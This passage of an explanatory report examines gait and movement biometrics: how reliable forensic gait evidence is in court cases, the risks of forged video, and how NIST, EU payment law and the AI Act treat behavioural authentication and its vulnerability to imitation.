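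There is little evidence about how accurate the analysts are. In an experiment by Birch and colleagues, experienced analysts compared a target walker with five suspects, any number of whom could be the target. They were right in 71% of cases, but did significantly worse when the clips came from different angles. Untrained people have done much worse, although on different tasks. Friends who saw only moving points of light on each other's joints picked the right name 36% to 38% of the time, when guessing would have given about 17%. With strangers, people did no better than chance.

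An error rate of 29% would be alarming if courts treated an analyst's opinion as an identification, but less so if the opinion is one clue among many and the jury knows the error rate. Birch's result also comes from a small research field in which the people who test the method often practise it.

The Royal Society's *Courtroom science primers launched today* (2017) announced two short guides for courts, one on DNA and one on gait. The British judiciary and two scientific academies intended them to give judges an independent account of each subject. Gait evidence was rare in court, but its use was expected to grow as cameras spread, according to the Law Gazette's report on the gait guide.

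The primer's summary, which Scoffield reproduces in full, calls the scientific evidence for current practice extremely limited. It finds no evidence that gait is unique at the level of detail analysts can measure, no verified error rates and no standard method. It also warns that ruling out a suspect is less well supported than it seems, because the same person may walk differently on another day. It concludes that gait analysis can hardly provide more than weak support for an identification.

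Asgeirsdottir told the court that the people who wrote the primer had no experience of forensic gait analysis and had not consulted anyone who did. Their inexperience may have led to mistakes about current practice, but it does not undermine the main criticism, because outsiders can check as well as practitioners whether anyone has published an error rate.

### From shared features to a likelihood ratio

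Two people can share a way of walking, so an analyst also needs to know how common it is. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observations if the recordings show the same person / probability of the observations if they show different people.

Suppose both figures turn the left foot inwards. If two recordings of the same person would show this feature 90% of the time, and 5% of other people have it, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.05, or 18. The observation is 18 times as likely if the recordings show one person as if they show two.

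The 5% figure is hard to establish. For a British database published in 2016, one analyst discreetly watched 1,007 passers-by in seven public places and recorded 28 features of their walks. The database is a useful start, but another observer might have judged the walks differently, and van Mastrigt and colleagues warn that the features may not be independent.

The English murder case Hashi shows why it matters whether gait features are independent. A podiatric surgeon, Barry Francis, told the jury that an inward-turning left foot would appear in fewer than 5% of people and knocking knees in fewer than 10%. If the two were unconnected, as he thought, at most 0.5% of people would have both, or 5,000 in a city of a million. But if half of the people with the inward-turning foot also had knocking knees, the combined share could be as high as 2.5%, or 25,000 people. Francis based his figures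 on his experience with patients, who may well walk differently from the general public.

In the Netherlands, a program has calculated likelihood ratios from the features of more than 100 randomly chosen people. Danish and British analysts have instead described the strength of the evidence in words, based on their experience. Asgeirsdottir used a scale on which "limited support" is one level above no help at all. She accepted in 2022 that analysts still had no database for judging how common a gait feature is.

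### The British code of practice

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice for Forensic Gait Analysis* (2020), produced with the Chartered Society of Forensic Sciences and the College of Podiatry, sets common rules for British analysts. They must weigh two opposing propositions, usually that the recordings show the same person and that they do not, and report the result on a published scale. Before starting a case, they must warn whoever commissions the work that gait features cannot currently pick out one person from the general population.

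The 2020 code is better understood as a professional standard than as a law about gait evidence. It came out before the Regulator had statutory powers. Forensic work in England and Wales has had a statutory code since October 2023, and the current version, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), took effect in October 2025. Its summary list of activities has no separate entry for gait analysis, though it includes specialist video analysis, which may cover some of the same work.

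### What judges have accepted

English courts heard evidence about a defendant's walk as early as 1839, when a bowed left leg and a limp helped to identify Thomas Jackson. Modern expert evidence on gait began with a robbery trial in London in 2000. Freckelton's *Guarding the Gait* reviews the main rulings since then in Canada, England and Australia.

In the Canadian murder case of Aitken, a security camera filmed a fatal shooting outside an apartment building. It had also filmed a person of similar build inspecting the door buzzers 18 hours earlier. A podiatrist, Hayden Kelly, found a "very strong likeness" between the accused and both figures, especially in the way their feet turned outwards. He said he would expect to see this in no more than 1% of the population. In 2008 the judge let the jury hear about the likeness but not the percentage, which she said lacked a scientific basis.

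The appeal court upheld her decision in 2012. It reasoned that Kelly's expertise came from long professional experience, so peer review and error rates had limited relevance. This reasoning is unconvincing because treating thousands of patients teaches a podiatrist to notice unusual feet but gives little feedback on whether two figures in blurred recordings are the same person. Freckelton adds that the jurors had no statistics to help them judge how much weight to give the likeness.

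The English Court of Appeal made a similar distinction in Otway in 2011. A podiatrist had compared the defendant with a driver in 20 seconds of surveillance footage. The trial judge let him point out similarities but not estimate how likely it was that the driver was someone else. The appeal judges agreed, mainly because the jurors could look for the features themselves instead of trusting him. They added that they were not endorsing podiatric evidence in general.

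Three years later, in Hashi, the same court also allowed percentages. The defence called the podiatrist who had given evidence in Otway, and he said the reference footage was too poor to analyse. The appeal judges thought the jury could settle that disagreement. The trial judge had told the jurors to rely only on features they could see.

In 2020, an Australian judge rejected gait evidence in the murder case of Crupi. Marcus Pandy, a professor of biomedical engineering, had measured step length, step frequency and speed in 95 clips and found the average step lengths in two groups of clips "remarkably similar". Under cross-examination, he agreed that he had sometimes rounded the number of steps and did not know the cameras' frame rates. He had also relied on the clocks in the recordings without checking them. The judge said there was no way of knowing whether the resulting errors were small.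 Pandy had never compared people on surveillance footage before, did not discuss differences between the walks and could not say how common such step lengths were. The judge also feared that the jury would give too much weight to the words "remarkably similar".

Pandy's evidence relied much more on measurement than the podiatrists' did, which gave the defence specific errors to ask about. An opinion formed by eye may contain as many errors, but they are harder to find.

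The most recent leading case is O'Neill. In August 2015 a man entered Jennifer Dornan's house near Belfast, stabbed her to death and set the house on fire. A neighbour's camera filmed him with his coat pulled over his head. Asgeirsdottir compared the filmed man's walk with Raymond O'Neill's and found limited support for the proposition that they were the same man.

Scoffield admitted the evidence for several reasons. Courts had accepted gait analysis many times, and the Sheffield tool and the 2020 code had addressed the lack of a standard method criticised in the primer. The defence relied on the primer but called no expert to defend it. He also thought the weakness of the opinion made it less dangerous, since limited support was unlikely to overwhelm a jury. He warned the jurors about the limitations and told them they should be able to see the features for themselves.

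The first reason carries little scientific weight, because admitting a method in court does not measure how often it is wrong. The tool does make the work more consistent, and Asgeirsdottir said that studies, including one of her own, had found it reliable. But even when two analysts agree on every feature of a walk, the people being compared may be different. The argument from weakness is better, though it depends on jurors giving the evidence as little weight as the expert did.

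The jury convicted O'Neill in April 2022. In December 2025 the appeal judges refused him permission to appeal over the gait evidence (Keegan, McCloskey and Fowler, 2025, *The King v Raymond O'Neill*). They did not need to decide how accurate gait analysis is, because the defence argued that the evidence was irrelevant and unfair and did not dispute the quality of the expert's work. They also noted that the Regulator's codes are only persuasive in Northern Ireland.

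| Case | Place | Expert's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aitken, 2008 and 2012 | Canada | Very strong likeness, in at most 1% of people | Likeness admitted, percentage excluded |
| Otway, 2011 | England | Similar posture and walk | Similarities admitted, probability of a match excluded |
| Hashi, 2014 | England | Six shared features, some uncommon | Admitted with percentages |
| Crupi, 2020 | Australia | Remarkably similar step lengths | Excluded |
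| O'Neill, 2022 and 2025 | Northern Ireland | Limited support | Admitted |

In O'Neill, the gait evidence was also a small part of the prosecution's case. O'Neill owned a similar coat, which disappeared after the murder, and a witness said she had heard him confess to killing someone. The conviction does not show that the gait comparison was right, because the jury could have convicted him without it.

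### The Capitol pipe bombs

On the evening of 5 January 2021, the day before the riot at the US Capitol, surveillance cameras filmed a masked person suspected of leaving pipe bombs near the headquarters of the Democratic and Republican parties. In November 2025 a news outlet reported that software had found a 94% match between this person's walk and that of a former police officer. In December the FBI charged someone else, a man from Virginia.

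He denies the charges, and no court has decided whether he is guilty. In July 2026 a judge set his trial for February 2027, according to ABC News' *Trial for alleged Jan. 6 pipe bomber set for February* (2026) and the Associated Press' *Judge sets trial date for Virginia man charged with planting pipe bombs* (2026). If the footage shows only one bomber, the software match and the charge cannot both be right.

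When a gait-recognition program reports a 94% match, the score measures how close two sets of numbers are, not the chance that two recordings show the same person. A programmer could change the scale so that the same two walks scored 70% or 99% without making the evidence stronger or weaker. To interpret the score, an investigator would need to know how often the program gives at least 94% to two recordings of the same person, and how often it does so for two different people. Those rates would have to come from footage of similar quality, with similar clothes and camera angles.

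Suppose the program gave a score of 94% or more in 80% of comparisons of the same person and in only 0.1% of comparisons of different people. The likelihood ratio would be 0.8 / 0.001, or 800, which is much stronger evidence than any of the British experts offered. But if 100,000 people could have been the bomber and nothing else distinguished them, about 100 innocent people would also score 94% or more. The chance that a particular high scorer was the bomber would be 0.8 / (0.8 + 100), or about 0.8%.

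If other evidence had already reduced the field to ten equally likely people, the same score would instead raise the odds from 1:9 to 800:9, a probability of about 99%. A program that compares only two walks doesn't take this other evidence into account, so it cannot calculate the probability of identity. A high score also means less if an investigator compared the footage with many people and reported only the best match.

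The public accusation in this case was based only on real footage of a person's walk and a number that was easy to misread, with no generated video involved.

### Forged footage and genuine footage called fake

Generated video could make such accusations more convincing. A forger could place the target in a scene they never visited, and if the forger based the video on the target's own walk, an honest gait analyst might find real similarities. The analyst could then describe the features correctly and still report limited support for the identification. The safeguard courts favour, letting jurors check the features themselves, would not help either, because an inward-turning foot is just as visible in a forged video as in a genuine one.

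Courts often use video to correct witnesses, which makes a false recording more dangerous. According to the Judicial Communications Office's *Court Dismisses Appeal by Raymond O'Neill* (2025), a neighbour said he had seen the defendant in a cream jacket on the night of the murder. Camera footage showed the defendant in a black fleece at the time, and the prosecution stopped relying on the neighbour's account. The footage was presumably right, but a forged recording could discredit an honest witness in the same way.

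The legal tests for identifying someone on video mostly assume that the video is real. Keegan and colleagues quote four accepted ways of using an image from a crime scene. Jurors can compare a clear image with the defendant, or someone who knows the defendant can recognise them in it. A witness who has studied the footage at length can compare it with a photograph, and a facial-mapping expert can give an opinion. All four address who is in the image, so a court has to establish separately that the image is genuine.

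Investigators can do this by tracing the file back to the camera and looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the recording. The Northern Irish case illustrates this, although nobody claimed that the footage was fake. One camera filmed the murderer leaving the house, and another filmed a man with a light-coloured coat a few streets away 4 minutes and 50 seconds later. Police walked the likely route in 3 minutes and 38 seconds. A girl had seen a man there at about the right time, and police later recovered a knife with Dornan's DNA from a garden near the route. A forger would have needed to alter both recordings and make them agree with the girl's account and the knife.

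Many recordings have much less support, especially clips that arrive by email or social media. A detector can help decide which ones to examine more closely, but the reliability of its result depends heavily on how common fakes are and whether it was trained on output from the same generator.

American courts have already dealt with faked video, though not with a generated walk. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in California, the plaintiffs submitted a video that supposedly showed a witness. The judge noticed a flat voice and repeated facial expressions, concluded that the video was fake and dismissed the case. Odd movement helped expose this forgery, but a better generator may not make the same mistakes.

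The opposite problem arose in *Huang v. Tesla* (2023), a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The driver's family wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded remarks on Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla's lawyers argued that he could not vouch for the recordings because famous people are often deepfaked. In a tentative ruling, the judge rejected this argument because it would let any public figure avoid responsibility for their own words. Real video becomes easier to deny as people better understand that video can be faked. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend.

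### Rules for evidence that might be fake

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever offers a recording to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they claim. A person who was present can confirm that it shows what happened, or a technician can explain how the camera system works and that it produces accurate results. The threshold is low, and the jury makes the final decision on authenticity. The rule worked reasonably well when a convincing forgery took skill and money, but a witness may now sincerely confirm a fake that resembles what they remember.

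The committee that advises on these rules has drafted a special procedure for deepfakes, Rule 901(c). A party who called a recording fake would first have to present evidence that it was. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely genuine than not. This would stop lawyers from casting doubt on videos without evidence, and would make it harder to use a video that there was good reason to suspect. In 2025 the committee kept the draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment.

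It went further with proposed Rule 707, which concerns a different problem. If a party offered a machine's conclusions without an expert witness, the judge would have to hold them to the same reliability standard as expert testimony. The rule would probably cover gait-matching scores, so a prosecutor could not just present a score of 94% and leave the jury to interpret it. It would do little about forged video, which is offered as a record of events rather than a machine's conclusion.

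Public comment on Rule 707 ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The Supreme Court must also approve any new federal rule and send it to Congress by 1 May of the year it takes effect. Rule 707 therefore cannot take effect before December 2027, several months after the pipe bomb trial is due to begin.

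## What authentication rules ask of movement biometrics

A login system has to accept or reject a sample within seconds, usually with nobody watching, while a court can spend days on a disputed gait comparison. The US federal rules for such systems are in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, whose volume on authentication, SP 800-63B-4, dates from July 2025. Organisations outside the federal government can adopt the rules voluntarily. The rules cover logging in over a network but not entering a building, so they don't apply to a camera that opens an office door for employees.

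### Movement alongside a physical key

NIST applies the same restrictions to gait, typing and mouse movements as to other biometrics. A biometric must be used together with a physical authenticator, such as a security key or a phone that stores a secret key, and users must always have a non-biometric alternative.

NIST allows only limited use of biometrics for authentication, partly because the false match rate does not account for active impersonation. A biometric comparison also gives only a probability, whereas a password is either right or wrong. Biometric characteristics are not secrets, either. NIST's examples are photographed faces and fingerprints left on objects, but anyone who walks down a street exposes their gait in a similar way.

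Systems must have an FMR of one in 10,000 or better against people who make no effort to impersonate the user, and NIST recommends an FNMR below 5%. The FMR limit used to be one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. Systems must now meet the stricter limit for every demographic group using the same fixed threshold, and testers must consider sex where it affects performance. Sex seems to affect gait recognition, since Gafurov's software wrongly matched pairs of men more often than pairs of women. A gait system would therefore have to meet the limit for comparisons between men, not just on average.

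To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit, testers would need about 30,000 independent comparisons without a single false match. A group of 246 people provides that many pairs, but pairs that share a person are not independent, so the test would need more people. The treadmill study had 18 targets. When NIST was drafting the rules, a group that writes guidance on biometric testing asked it to require an "adequate confidence level" (Biometrics Security iTC's *Comment Template for: NIST SP 800-63-4 Suite* (2023)). The final rule refers testers to an ISO/IEC standard but does not specify a confidence level.

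Two other requirements are hard for gait to meet. The user must present a new biometric sample for each login, so someone at a desk would have to get up and walk. The system must also establish that the user meant to log in. NIST notes that a phone's camera may capture a face while the owner is doing something else, and in such cases it requires a deliberate step such as tapping a button. A phone in a pocket can record its owner's walk all day, so gait would need a deliberate step too, which removes much of its convenience. Typing fits the rules better because many people already type when they log in.

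### False samples and injected data

NIST's rules on detecting false samples at the sensor depend on the biometric.

| Biometric | Rule |
|---|---|
| Face | Detection required |
| Iris and fingerprint | Detection recommended |
| Voice | Comparison prohibited |
| Gait, typing and mouse movements | No specific rule |

NIST also recommends that biometric systems accept fewer than 7% of impostors' false samples in tests, a measure called the impostor attack presentation accept rate. The recommendation covers biometric systems in general, so a gait system should meet it even though it is not specifically required to include a detector.

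A detector would be hard to specify for gait, because a person imitating someone's walk leaves no telltale traces. A face system can look for the edge of a mask or the glow of a screen. The accept rate is still useful, because it does not matter whether a detector or the recogniser rejects the impostor.

NIST recommends that the service guard against injection attacks by checking the sensor and the device that contains it. The service can authenticate the sensor, rely on performance tests or check signed information about the device. NIST also prefers the comparison to happen on the user's own device, because an attack on a central system could affect many people at once. If the comparison is central, NIST requires the service to authenticate the sensor or device before it captures a sample, and requires the data to travel over a protected channel.

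These requirements would make it harder to inject false mouse movements, as Tan and colleagues did in their experiments, but ordinary equipment may not meet them easily. The protected channel has to start at the sensor or at a device that resists having its sensor replaced, but anyone can unplug a standard mouse.

NIST also limits guessing. After five consecutive failed attempts, or ten if the system has a detector that meets the recommendations, each further attempt must wait at least 30 seconds. After 50 failures, or 100 with such a detector, the system must switch off biometric login. At an FMR of one in 10,000, 50 independent attempts by ordinary strangers would have about a 0.5% chance of at least one success. The limits give much less protection against a forgery that works on the first or second attempt.

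### Monitoring after login

The rules are looser once the user has logged in. NIST allows a service to monitor the session for signs of fraud, for example by checking typing rhythm, location and browser settings. If something looks wrong, the service should ask the user to log in again, end the session or alert its staff.

NIST does not set an error rate for this monitoring. That is reasonable if an error only leads to another login, but a service could also use the monitoring to lock people out. NIST also requires a privacy risk assessment that covers how the data is collected, stored and processed.

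### Comparing the 7% limit with the experiments

The treadmill study is the easiest to compare with NIST's limits, because it reported all three kinds of error.

| Measure | NIST's limit | Treadmill study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strangers accepted | 0.01% | 4% |
| Genuine users rejected | 5% | 11% |
| Impostors accepted | 7% | 26% |

The rate was also above 7% for Abdrabou and colleagues' imitators (37.8%) and for copied clothing, which reached 15% even with Hadid and colleagues' defence. The trained mimes never passed, and the rate for Ling and colleagues' touch system stayed below 0.90%.

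None of the gait results can show that a product would fail NIST's test, mainly because the experiments used much looser thresholds. The treadmill systems accepted ordinary strangers 400 times as often as NIST allows. A threshold strict enough to meet that limit would stop some of the imitator's attempts, but nobody has reported how many. It would also reject more genuine users, and these systems already rejected more than twice the recommended share.

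A presentation attack test also involves attacking a complete system through its sensor. The treadmill researchers recorded the imitator's walks with a real phone but ran the comparisons later, with no limit on attempts and no other checks. Most experiments with generated data, including the typing forgeries that passed about 95% of the time, bypassed the sensor. They therefore count as injection attacks, for which NIST sets no acceptable success rate.

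Test results also depend on which imitators and targets are chosen. A tester can present the same mask to a camera hundreds of times, but people vary from one attempt to the next, and one imitator may suit only some targets, as in the treadmill study. If a system accepted 61% of imitations of one user in ten and none of the rest, its average acceptance rate would be 6.1%, which would meet the 7% recommendation even though a tenth of its users were exposed.

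Even a system that meets the recommendation can be weak against repeated attempts. If each attempt had a 7% chance of succeeding and the attempts were independent, an impostor would get in within five attempts about 30% of the time. A useful gait test would report results for each target and for a series of attempts, at the threshold the product uses.

### Test standards still in progress

The usual standard for presentation attack tests is ISO/IEC 30107-3, which ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* describes as the long-standing benchmark. NIST recommends testing under it and following a standard on security evaluation. ISO/IEC 19792 is one that NIST lists, and its new edition (ISO, 2025) covers recognition performance, presentation attack detection and privacy.

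The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, also distinguishes ordinary strangers from attackers. In 2017 it replaced the term "active impostor attempt" with "zero-effort impostor attempt", according to the revision history in its *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025). The previous version, *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024), sets separate criteria for false acceptance and accepted attacks. A company that advertises only its false acceptance rate therefore omits the result most relevant to forged movement, the rate of accepted attacks.

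Standards for injection attacks are newer. The European specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* came out in November 2024 for an initial three years of provisional use. After two years, the standards body CEN asks its members whether to make it a full European standard, so that review is due about now. The specification covers more than faces, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. But it does not assess how well cryptographic protections work, so a product that signs its sensor data would need separate tests.

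The international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European one and will probably grade attacks by difficulty, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. ISO lists it as a working draft. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that publication is planned for 2027 and that the laboratory iBeta already offers tests against the European standard. ISO has also approved work on another standard, ISO/IEC 26655, for testing detectors of biometric deepfakes.

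Organisations that want certification against NIST's rules do not have to wait for these standards. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which runs a certification programme, has issued criteria for the 2025 version. But a general standard cannot settle how skilled a gait imitator should be or how long they may practise. Scores for two gait products cannot be compared until someone defines those conditions.

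### Is voice a precedent for gait?

NIST bans voice comparison in a single sentence among its rules on presentation attacks. That placement suggests concern about copied voices, but NIST gives no reason there.

There is a good case for treating gait the same way as voice. People speak and walk in front of others, are often recorded doing both, and cannot easily change how they do either. Software can already generate both speech and gait. It can also generate convincing faces, but NIST still allows face recognition because systems can be required to detect false samples. Gait has no comparable requirement, and no established test to base one on. Waiting for a public case of forged gait before acting would also be risky, since a successful forgery may go unnoticed.

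An attacker needs only a loudspeaker to play a copied voice into a microphone. To fake a walk, the attacker has to move the phone in the right way or feed in data that bypasses its motion sensors. The service may also have more control over the sensor than it does with voice. A bank that identifies callers by voice receives the sound through whatever telephone they use, but an app can check whether motion data came from a particular phone.

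NIST mentions voice and gait in the same list of biometrics but bans only voice. This may be because it considers gait safer, but it is just as possible that few federal services have asked to use gait.

The precedent fits a service that accepts walking video from a remote camera, because the service would have little control over the sensor and generated video already deceives some recognisers. It fits less well when a phone checks its own motion sensors and also holds a secret key. Face recognition is a better model for that design, with approval depending on a test against skilled imitators.

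### Behaviour in European payment law

European payment law does not share the American ban on voice. Under the current directive, banks and other payment companies must often use strong customer authentication, which requires at least two elements from different categories: something the user knows, has or is. The last category is called inherence, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) includes behaviour in it.

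In its 2019 opinion, the EBA accepts voice recognition, typing rhythm and the angle at which someone holds a device as inherence. The full list, reproduced in Norton Rose Fulbright's *EBA delivers opinion clarifying key elements of strong customer authentication*, also includes heart rate and other body movement patterns that identify the user, for example through a wearable device. A memorised swiping path does not count as inherence and would probably count as knowledge, because the user could tell it to someone else. The EBA confirmed in a later answer, *Use of behavioural data for SCA*, that behavioural data can qualify, subject to data protection law.

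The main condition is that the devices and software must have a "very low probability" of authenticating an unauthorised person as the payer. Neither the rule as the EBA quotes it nor the EBA's answers give a number for that probability. The wording is broader than NIST's false match rate in one respect, because it covers people who imitate the payer as well as those who make no effort to. But without a number or a prescribed test, a bank and its supervisor may disagree about whether a system is good enough.

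Derek Dempsey, a consultant, asked the EBA whether an authentication decision could rest half on typing rhythm and half on other data, such as location. He worried that typing rhythm was unproven and that vendors were adding other data because they lacked confidence in it. The EBA answered in *On the requirements for 'inherence' in strong customer authentication (SCA)* that the behavioural element must meet the requirements for inherence by itself. Banks may use location and browser data as extra security, but not to make up for weak recognition.

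European law also allows a password to be combined with typing rhythm, without a physical authenticator, which NIST does not. The security of this combination is questionable. The two elements must be independent, so that a breach of one does not make the other less reliable, but malicious software that records someone typing a password can also capture the rhythm. Eizaguirre-Peral and colleagues tested much the same situation.

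If a forged sample gets through, the bank usually pays first. In October 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a Polish customer who lost about €700 after entering her banking details on a fake website. Her bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) explains that banks must refund unauthorised payments immediately unless they have reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and report those grounds to the authorities. They can seek the money back afterwards if they prove gross negligence. A bank would have a much weaker argument for negligence if someone forged a customer's walk than if the customer had been careless with a password.

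### The next payment regulation

The EU is close to replacing these rules. The Council, which represents member governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). In early November, Parliament still had to vote, so the new regulation was not yet law.

The Council of the EU's *Confirmation of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2026) gives behaviour a larger role outside the login. Payment companies would have to monitor transactions for fraud, and the payer's payment company could process "environmental and behavioural characteristics" typical of the payer's normal use of their security credentials. A company that failed to monitor a payment would be liable if the payer lost money. Companies could keep the data for at most five years after the customer left.

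They would also have to share some information about suspected fraud with each other, but not these behavioural characteristics. This exception is sensible because if every bank held a copy of a customer's typing pattern, a breach at one could help an impostor at all of them.

Monitoring could also help a company decide when to skip strong authentication, under conditions based on risk. This would give an impostor more reason to imitate a customer's rhythm, because a good imitation could remove some of the usual checks as well as avoid the extra ones that an unusual rhythm triggers.

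### Identification in public places

Payment law concerns customers who claim an identity. The EU's AI Act (2024) covers police searches, which may involve people who do not know that a camera has recorded them. The Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, and its introductory text mentions gait and keystrokes.

The EU AI Act prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. The prohibition has applied since February 2025 and covers gait as well as faces. It does not cover systems that only verify a claimed identity.

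Where remote identification remains legal, the Act's high-risk rules generally require two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. This safeguard may work less well for gait than for faces, because even experienced analysts often make mistakes when comparing walks.

### Four possible policies

Logging in by movement alone would be convenient and would help people who struggle with passwords. It makes sense where mistakes do little harm, as when a shared headset loads each family member's settings. NIST rules it out for accounts, even at its lowest level of assurance, where other methods can be used alone. The published error rates support that decision. A stranger with ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN gets in 0.1% of the time, while the treadmill systems accepted 4% of ordinary strangers' samples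 on the first attempt.

Movement could instead be a second factor, used with a physical key. A thief would then need both the device and a passable imitation of the owner's gait, which most phone thieves probably have neither the skill nor the recordings to produce. A PIN is much harder to guess, but someone who watches the owner enter it can repeat it immediately, so gait has some value as a second factor despite its worse error rates. Before relying on it for anything important, a service should have test results against trained imitators and a way to authenticate the sensor.

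The evidence best supports a third policy, using movement as a background risk signal. A bank can ask for another login when a customer's typing changes, and the customer loses only a few seconds if the alarm is false. An impostor also has to keep up the imitation for the whole session. But the bank should not treat familiar movement as proof of identity, because it may be copied. It also needs to allow for people whose movements change through injury, illness or a new keyboard, who would otherwise face repeated extra checks.

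Privacy is the main objection to this policy. A login check can capture a short sample and delete it, but monitoring collects movement data for as long as someone uses the service. That data can reveal more than identity. For example, software can screen silhouettes for scoliosis. Asking for consent does not solve this, because NIST considers consent appropriate only when users can reasonably be expected to assess and accept the risk they are sharing, and few people could judge what a record of their movements might reveal in ten years.

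Some services may therefore decide not to use movement at all, so that they don't have to collect the data or deal with a copied gait. People can replace a leaked password but not their natural walk. NIST mentions template protection, which makes the stored record replaceable, although few such products are available. This helps if someone steals the protected record from a database, but not if they have a recording of the walk itself, since the same movements would also match the replacement record. Gestures that people perform on request, such as a signature in the air, are easier to replace, but people have to remember them, like a password.

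The argument against using movement biometrics is strongest at login, where security keys work better. But a bank that also stopped monitoring movement in the background would lose the kind of check that caught the intruder in the Royal Bank of Scotland case, who had already logged in.
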